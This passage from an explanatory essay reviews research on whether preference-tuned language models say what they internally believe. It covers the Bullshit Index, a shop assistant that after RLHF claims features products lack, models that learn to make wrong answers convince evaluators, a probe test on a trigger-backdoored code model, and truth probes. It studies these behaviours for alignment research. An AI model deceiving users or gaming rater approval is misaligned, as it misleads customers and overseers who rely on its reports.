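Some of that information seems to survive. The RLVR model that reported complete certainty about every HotpotQA answer still gave higher token probabilities to its right answers, with an AUROC of 0.72. The model trained on maths problems, however, had an AUROC of only 0.52 on them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting three answers from models trained with RLVR to give one. On medical diagnosis, three separate samples contained 0.62 correct answers on average, while a single request for three different answers produced 0.67. On HotpotQA the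 figures were 0.17 and 0.23, but on programming tasks the single request brought no gain. The differences are small, but they suggest that training had made the alternative answers rare without removing them.

Overconfident answer probabilities are therefore weak evidence of whether a model was trained to be right or to please raters. Good calibration is no easier to interpret when training has rewarded it directly. When Tan and colleagues changed the reward to penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse, the models' stated confidence generally shifted accordingly. If a model outputs "70%" after such training, the number may reflect its uncertainty, or the model may have learned which number gets the highest reward on questions of that kind.

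The Brier term would also work with approval in place of correctness, but it would then train the model to predict approval. Suppose raters approve of 90% of a set of answers, but only 70% are correct. If the reward scores the model's stated confidence against approval, the model does best by stating 90% for these answers. It would then be perfectly calibrated to approval but overconfident about correctness by 20 percentage points.

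## Experiments comparing what tuned models believe with what they say

A model's confidence is only indirect evidence of whether tuning has changed the information the model has or just what it says. A more direct experiment measures the two separately, before and after RLHF. Researchers estimate how probable the model considers a statement by asking it a neutral question, and they record what it tells a user about the same statement. If the estimates stay accurate while the claims shift towards what raters like, tuning has changed what the model says without removing the information it has.

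### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment of this kind in *Machine Bullshit*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws* gives the example of a used-car salesman who picks his talking points for their effect on the buyer.

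The measure needs two numbers for each statement. The belief is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, and the claim is 1 if the model tells the user that it is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is then

index = 1 − |r|

r = √(q(1 − q)) × (mean belief where the claim is 1 − mean belief where it is 0) / (standard deviation of belief)

where q is the share of claims that are 1. This r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

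Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that each of five products has a certain feature, and a 10% probability for each of five others. If it tells customers that only the first five have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, r falls to one third and the index rises to 0.67. If it claims the feature for only the other five, r is −1 and the index is 0 again, because the index measures indifference to the truth and these claims still depend on what the model believes.

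### A shop assistant before and after tuning

In the main test, Marketplace, the model acts as an assistant in an online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices, and asks which have a required feature. The assistant also sees a table of eight features for each product. Liang and colleagues took 1,200 such scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be most pleased to hear that it had the feature.

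A second language model classified the claim in each reply as positive, negative or uncertain. To measure the belief, the researchers asked the assistant model whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and used the probability of the first token of its answer. This probability is a token confidence like those that earlier studies measured on exam questions.

The tuned models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They were versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, tuned on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of shop conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a person, played the customer and chose the conversation it preferred. In the published examples, the models already reply like polished assistants before this tuning, so they had probably been through post-training, in which case the experiment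 measures the effect of further preference tuning.

In one example, a customer wants a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The table lists the button for two ovens and has no entry for the third, which is the cheapest. Before tuning, the model named the first two and described the third as unclear. Afterwards, it described all three as having the button and recommended the third.

This was typical. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the feature for the cheapest product.

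| Entry for the feature | Llama 3 8B: before | After | Llama 2 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After tuning, the association between the table entry and the claim for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, about the same as in the ten-product example, where the model claimed the feature for four of the five products it believed lacked it. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of replies receiving the top rating of 5 after tuning, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

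After the tuning, Llama 3 8B seems to need far less evidence to say yes, which is not quite the same as being indifferent to the truth. Before the tuning, it was about 7 times as likely to claim the feature when it was present as when it was absent. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a "yes" gave the customer very little information. But it was still about 20 times as likely to deny the feature when it was absent as when it was present, much as before, so its "no" was still good evidence, which an indifferent assistant's would not be. The index can't distinguish a bias toward saying yes from a disregard for the truth.

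Liang and colleagues also had a language model label four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, paltering (using true statements to mislead) became 57.8% more frequent, and unverified claims became 55.6% more frequent. These labels are weaker evidence than the claims about features, because people who labelled 30 replies from another test in the same way agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. However, the model's labels matched the majority's in 70% to 90% of cases.

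### What the raters could see

*RLHS* trained some models on ratings that simulated customers gave a conversation before finding out whether the product did what the assistant said. It trained others on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the customer knew whether the product met the requirement. Then 200 human participants each shopped with one of the two kinds of model.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction at once (out of 5) | Satisfaction after learning the facts | Share of buyers who regretted the purchase |
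|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Both models learned from raters' approval, without access to correct answers. The second model served its users better because its raters knew more. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that it tracks truth independently of approval, since a model that tracked only approval would learn the same accuracy from well-informed raters.

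The shop experiments used simulated raters in training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, is better known because people judged the results. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies. The programming task rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

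After the training, 35 evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness hardly improved. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Error rate: before | After | Wrong outputs approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
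| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. In one case, a tuned model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program was more readable and passed 58% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

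These results compare approval with correctness but don't measure belief. The closest thing to a measure of belief was a probe of the model's activations. The same kind of probe had been almost perfect (AUROC 0.993) at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF model's programs, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had information about its errors that the probe missed, or it may have had none, in which case it was mistaken and its mistakes had become harder to spot.

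### The missing stories

On the reading task, the second explanation now looks much more likely. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

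They then reran the set-up with general preferences, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories off again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

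Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers have to truncate texts, and that a judge without the passage realistically represents people who have no time to check a long document. That fairly describes some raters. But a model that has not seen the relevant part of a story has no accurate belief for its claims to contradict, and even a model that tracks truth would have had to guess.

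The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task. They did not repeat the human evaluations either, so the evaluators' measured error rates still stand. The study is still good evidence that a reward that doesn't depend on whether answers are true can make wrong answers more convincing, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could distinguish them from correct ones.

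### Disagreement without preference tuning

A measured gap between what a model believes and what it says needn't come from seeking approval. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found such gaps in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early base models that had never had preference tuning. For each two-option question, they took one answer from the probabilities the model gave to the two options and another from a linear probe trained on the model's activations to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The datasets were BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements written by crowdworkers).

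| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model's output | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe did better every time, which other researchers had taken as a sign that models "know" more than they say. Liu and colleagues looked at how confident each method was when the two disagreed, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

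- *Confabulation*: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't mean to imply any intention.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the output are each more accurate on different questions.

Only "deception" resembles a model that has the right answer and gives another, and it was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. In many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated on uncertain questions, where it favored one answer only slightly but was right a little more often than the confident output. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with the weight fitted on 500 examples, beat the probe alone in four of the six cases and raised GPT-J's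 accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%. If the probe had simply read out the model's knowledge and the output had distorted it, adding the output back should not have helped.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe's errors were also common. The model's outputs on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might well have changed this result. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ.

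The Bullshit Index does not make these distinctions. Because r is a correlation, it stays the same if all the beliefs move proportionally closer together. In the example of the ten products, the index is 0.67 whether the model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% or of 55% and 45%. In the first case, the model tells customers that four products have a feature even though it gives each only a 10% chance of having it. In the second, it makes the same claim at 45%, which is close to guessing and nearer to confabulation.

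### Whether the belief measure survives tuning

Liang and colleagues conclude that their tuned model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. They support this with a plot of how often the models claimed a feature at each level of belief. After RLHF the models made many more positive claims, especially where their measured belief was low. But the paper does not report how accurate the beliefs were before and after tuning. The researchers could have calculated this from the product table, which gives the right answer whenever it has an entry.

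That figure matters because the index also rises when the measure of belief gets worse. In the example of the ten products, suppose the model tells customers the truth about all of them, but tuning scrambles its answers to the belief question, so that two of the five high beliefs become low and one of the five low beliefs becomes high. The index then rises from 0 to 0.59, even though every claim is still true.

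In Marketplace the claims did become false. After tuning, Llama 3 8B claimed absent features far more often but was less likely to deny a feature that was present (3.7% before and 1.2% after). This is evidence against mere confusion, because a model that could no longer read the table should make mistakes in both directions. If tuning had led the model to misread the table optimistically, it should have given the same optimistic answers to the belief question, which would have brought belief and claim together and lowered the index. The index rose, which suggests that tuning affected what the model told customers more than its answers to the neutral question.

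This is a reasonable inference, but it treats one output of the tuned model as its belief and another as its claim. The belief question uses token probabilities, which post-training often distorts. It also forces a choice between yes and no, and neither is correct when the table has no entry. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. Whether an answer to a neutral question counts as a belief depends on further conditions, such as whether it also guides what the model does elsewhere.

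The index is even harder to interpret on another test, BullshitEval, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. Liang and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw that the assistant ought to disclose. An ideal assistant would believe in the flaw and disclose it every time, so neither its beliefs nor its statements would vary, and there would be no correlation to measure. If it occasionally failed to disclose the flaw for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, it would score close to 1, like a model indifferent to the truth. The researchers also give no scores for these two larger models before RLHF, so the results don't show how RLHF changed them.

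The evidence that tuning separates claims from beliefs comes from two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, tuned for a single task on simulated preferences. The models only had to look up the facts in the prompt, which makes it easier to know what information they had and probably makes them more likely to retain it after tuning. Tuning could affect facts recalled from pretraining differently, but researchers need a measure of belief that does not rely on the model's own answers to test this.

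## Truth directions in factual statements and the negation test

A probe could measure a model's beliefs without relying on its replies, because it uses the activations the model computes while processing a statement. If true and false statements produce activations on opposite sides of a boundary, the direction across that boundary is a truth direction. Researchers have found such directions in many models, but they disagree about what else the directions might track, and much of the disagreement concerns sentences containing the word "not".

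### Training a probe on labelled statements

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually use the activations for a statement's final token. A token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole statement.

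Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the common linear kind of probe. They give the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false, and record the activations h at one layer. They subtract the average activations μ of the training statements and fit

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

Here w contains one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts w to make the correct labels as probable as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. The fitted w is the truth direction for that layer. For the city statements, the researchers trained on 1,116 examples and tested on 478 others.

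In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prefer a simpler method than fitting weights. They set w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Fitted weights adjust to cancel out other features that vary among the training statements, so they can separate true statements from false ones well while pointing away from the direction along which the model represents truth. The two methods classify statements about equally well, but changing a model's activations along the difference of averages has more effect on its output.

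Both methods need labels, and a probe learns to predict the labels whether or not they are correct. Someone has to know the answers to provide correct labels, so these probes can be used on questions that people can't yet answer only if the probes generalise from questions that people can answer.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels, because training on people's text or ratings can pass on their mistakes. They relied only on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

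Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and another that ends in "No" (x⁻). The researchers record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. They then train a linear probe p to minimise the average over all questions of

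[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by giving every statement a probability of 50%.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

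The loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because it stays the same if the probe swaps all its answers. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can never score below 50%. The confidence term also pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after Burns and colleagues corrected for a bias towards one of the two options, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. In one test, they put wrongly answered questions before each new question. The accuracy of one model's answers, after the same correction, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have kept its knowledge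 while its answers got worse, though the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the models behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct.

### Other features that fit

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. For any such property, such as whether the question contains the letter q, a probe can give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero.

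The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe on real activations might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

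In another version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added that everyone agreed with her. A sentence after each review gave Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model gave a similar result, but it was equally clear only when the researchers had Alice repeat her opinion several times.

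This kind of mistake matters most for distinguishing truth from approval, because the method detected what an admired judge had said. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. That explanation is harder to apply to their third experiment, where Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt's examples showed her classifying texts by topic and always mislabelling those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while performing relatively well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also used no labels remained highly accurate.

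One of those simpler methods ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Burns and colleagues found that it scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict. The consistency condition therefore seems to contribute little to CCS's results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording, and relies on the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

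Sometimes the method doesn't even remove the effect of wording. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied CCS to plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At one layer, a small neural-network probe achieved a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of only 57%. The probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each were true.

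Levinstein and Herrmann add an objection that better data would not remove. If most people believe a statement, most people will reject its negation. "Most people believe this" is therefore about as consistent across negation as "this is true", so a loss that measures only consistency cannot distinguish truth from popular opinion.

### Classifiers that failed on "not"

Negation is a good test for probes trained on labels too. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair Paris with France, but only the first is true. A probe that detects whether the words of a statement belong together will do well on affirmative statements and label their negations the wrong way round.

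Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) was an early study of probes trained on labels. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, its probes were small neural networks trained on true and false statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, with fairly impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B at three late layers, confirmed that they transferred between topics, and then tested them on negated versions of some of the statements.

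| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements only | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training that included negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

When the training data contained only affirmative statements, five of the six results were worse than guessing. Adding negations helped less than one might expect, even though the training data then included the affirmative version of every test statement. But for the test on scientific facts, the added negations made up 550 of more than 16,000 training statements, or about 3%, so a classifier could fit them poorly with little loss of training accuracy.

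### Directions that transfer across topics

Marks and Tegmark suspected that earlier datasets were too messy. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, and added negated versions of the first two kinds. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Negated statements also help separate truth from probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between being true and being probable was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore get most of the negated statements wrong.

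Plots of the activations showed true and false statements in separate clusters, but the direction between the clusters varied. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" statements about numbers separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent both truth and something like "close association", and that larger models rely more on truth, the more abstract feature. If so, training on statements and their negations together should help, because close association correlates with truth in the statements and with falsehood in their negations.

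A probe's accuracy alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for calling a feature found by a probe a belief, and one is that the model uses it.

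Marks and Tegmark provide some evidence that models use truth directions. They asked Llama 2 13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, after two worked examples. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement moved the model's answer towards "true". They also report that changing activations along the directions they found can make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

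### What the wording alone predicts

A probe might also exploit patterns in how the statements are worded. To test this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the statements, without using a language model. If a probe is no more accurate than these classifiers, its accuracy is no evidence that the model adds information beyond the wording.

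On the two sets of number comparisons, the floor was 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those sets shows next to nothing about the model. The statements spell their numbers out, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and a classifier can learn from the words which numbers tend to be the larger ones. Transfer between datasets is a better test, because cues in the wording of one rarely carry over to another. Garg compared the floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published:

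| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish words, affirmative | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The results for Spanish words are strong evidence that the models represent something common to facts about cities, numbers and vocabulary. Any wording that Garg's classifiers could detect can't explain these results, because the classifiers did no better than guessing. A better text classifier might improve on that, but it would have to score above 0.96 to account for the results.

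The last two rows show why the training data matter. A text classifier that has memorised "Paris" and "France" as a true pair will give the wrong answer when "not" appears between them, so it can score below 0.50. When Marks and Tegmark trained only on affirmative city statements, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model did hardly better than that on the negated ones. Even in the largest of these models, a probe could fail the negation test, but it passed when the training data forced it to ignore such associations.

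### Separating truth from polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposes that two directions explain these failures. A general direction puts true statements on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction does the same for affirmative statements but swaps the sides for negated ones. Poulis and colleagues summarise and test this explanation.

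A short calculation shows what follows. Write g for the general direction and s for the polarity-dependent one, with their lengths measuring how strongly the activations vary along each. The averages for true and false affirmative statements then differ along g + s, and those for negated statements along g − s. The angle between these two directions depends on the sign of

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

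If s is longer than g, the result is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the lengths are equal, the two directions are at right angles and the probe does no better than guessing on negated statements. If g is longer, the probe works on both kinds of statement. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels s and leaves g.

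Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in a single model. They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probes in the middle layers worked well on negated statements too.

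The relative strength of the two directions reversed over the same layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were first opposed, then at right angles and finally aligned.

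The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement between studies, but probably not all of it. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, far beyond the early layers where the probes of Poulis and colleagues failed. Levinstein and Herrmann also used an older model, more varied statements and nonlinear classifiers, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

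### Statements that take more steps to check

The evidence gets weaker when checking a statement takes more than looking up a fact or two. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Probes trained on statements listing two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0, while those trained on statements listing five had an AUROC of 0.82. Most of the drop came with the third city. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, but with three it has to count.

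Transfer was even worse, with a probe trained on the two-city lists having an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. In arithmetic, probes worked well on single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" but poorly on expressions with two or three operations, and the signal appeared in later layers than for simple facts. All four instruction-tuned models tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, showed the same limit.

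These failures have at least two possible causes. The model may have evaluated whether the statement was true but represented the result in a form that a linear probe misses, or it may never have evaluated the statement. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how well the models themselves judged the statements, so their results can't distinguish between these causes. Burns and colleagues had already noted that a probe works only if the model can evaluate a statement and does so while processing it.

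Asking the model to evaluate a statement can change the truth direction. With the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Other wordings of the instruction gave directions close to each other. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to simple facts when the prompt contained an instruction. If the direction represents a belief, then how the model represents that belief depends on whether someone has asked about it. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore not measure the same thing in a conversation.

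### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the assumption, used so far, that every statement is either true or false. Suppose someone invents a city called Velmora and a country called Tarsenia. "The city of Velmora is in Tarsenia" is not true, but its negation is hardly a fact about the world either.

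An ordinary probe must still place both statements on a single scale from false to true. A value of 50% might mean that the model has conflicting information, that it has none, or that the statement has no truth value. The probe was not trained on such statements, so the value it gives them may not be near 50%. It might confidently classify the sentence about Velmora as false, and an experimenter could mistake this for knowledge.

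CCS has the assumption built into its loss. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a form of the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is true or false. The training rewards an arbitrary choice between the two Velmora statements. A probe that gave each a probability of 10% would have a loss of 0.65, while a probe that picked one at random, giving it 90% and the other 10%, would have a loss of 0.01.

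Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose probes with more than two classes, which can treat "neither" as a separate category. According to Poulis and colleagues, these probes also use the statement's tokens as a collection instead of only the last token. With three classes, a low probability of "true" no longer implies a high probability of "false". This matters when comparing what a model believes with what it tells a user, because inventing an answer when it has no information is a different failure from contradicting information it has.

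### Truth or wide acceptance

Some models represent a feature that matches the accepted answer on simple facts. Probes for this feature, when trained on suitable data and applied to the right layers, pass the negation test, transfer between topics and predict truth much better than is possible from the wording alone. These results count against several rival explanations, including that the probes detect familiar word pairs, probable text or the word "not".

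The negation and transfer results don't count against the explanation that the feature tracks whether a claim is widely accepted. People accept that Paris is in France and reject the claim that it is not, so a feature for wide acceptance would pass the negation test as easily as a feature for truth. It would also transfer from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would do equally well, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by the scientific community. They think the problem goes beyond careless data selection. Researchers need to be sure of the answer to label a statement, so they leave out disputed claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements. This is sensible when testing whether a model represents facts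 at all, but it removes the cases where truth and opinion are most likely to differ.

Mistakes in the labels would make this problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which most people would say but is not clearly true. If a dataset labels such beliefs as true, a probe for wide acceptance will score higher than a probe for truth.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a truth direction could arise from text alone. Its starting point is the idea that false statements tend to occur together. In a set of news articles, annotators judged about 2% of the events they were certain about to be false, and two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict the next statement.

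The researchers tested this with very small models trained on sequences of four tokens, each with a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In some sequences both attributes were the usual ones for their subjects, and in the rest both were random. The models first memorised which attribute went with which subject. Later, they developed a linear separation between true and false sequences, and used it to become more confident about the second attribute when the first was right. In the simplest version, the separation came from comparing the attribute the model had memorised with the one in the text.

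In this artificial world, "true" means only that an attribute is the one most often paired with its subject. If the most common pairing were a misconception, the model would learn the same direction, with the misconception on the "true" side. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that real models encode similarly, as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A truth direction might therefore have the same weakness as a base model's calibration, since both could reflect what people usually write.

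The popularity of particular claims explains one result less well. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe that Poulis and colleagues had trained only on single arithmetic operations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Few people have ever written down most of those sums, so the shared feature is unlikely to be how often people make the claim. It could be whether the statement agrees with the answer the model itself retrieves or computes, much like the comparison in the small models. That answer is right for a sum if the model calculates correctly, but for a popular misconception it may be the popular answer.

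To separate truth from acceptance, an experimenter would need statements that are true but widely rejected, or false but widely believed, and a way to verify them without relying on popular opinion. A narrower test uses a single user's mistaken opinion about an accepted fact, and some researchers have tried this with probes on sycophantic answers.

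## Truth probes tested on flattery, in base and chat models

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on cases where a user states a mistaken opinion about an accepted fact, so the true answer differs from the one the user wants to hear. A probe that has found a direction for truth should still separate true answers from false ones in these cases. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly failed this test, and they did worse in chat models, which have been through post-training, than in the base models they were built from.

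### How the test sets work

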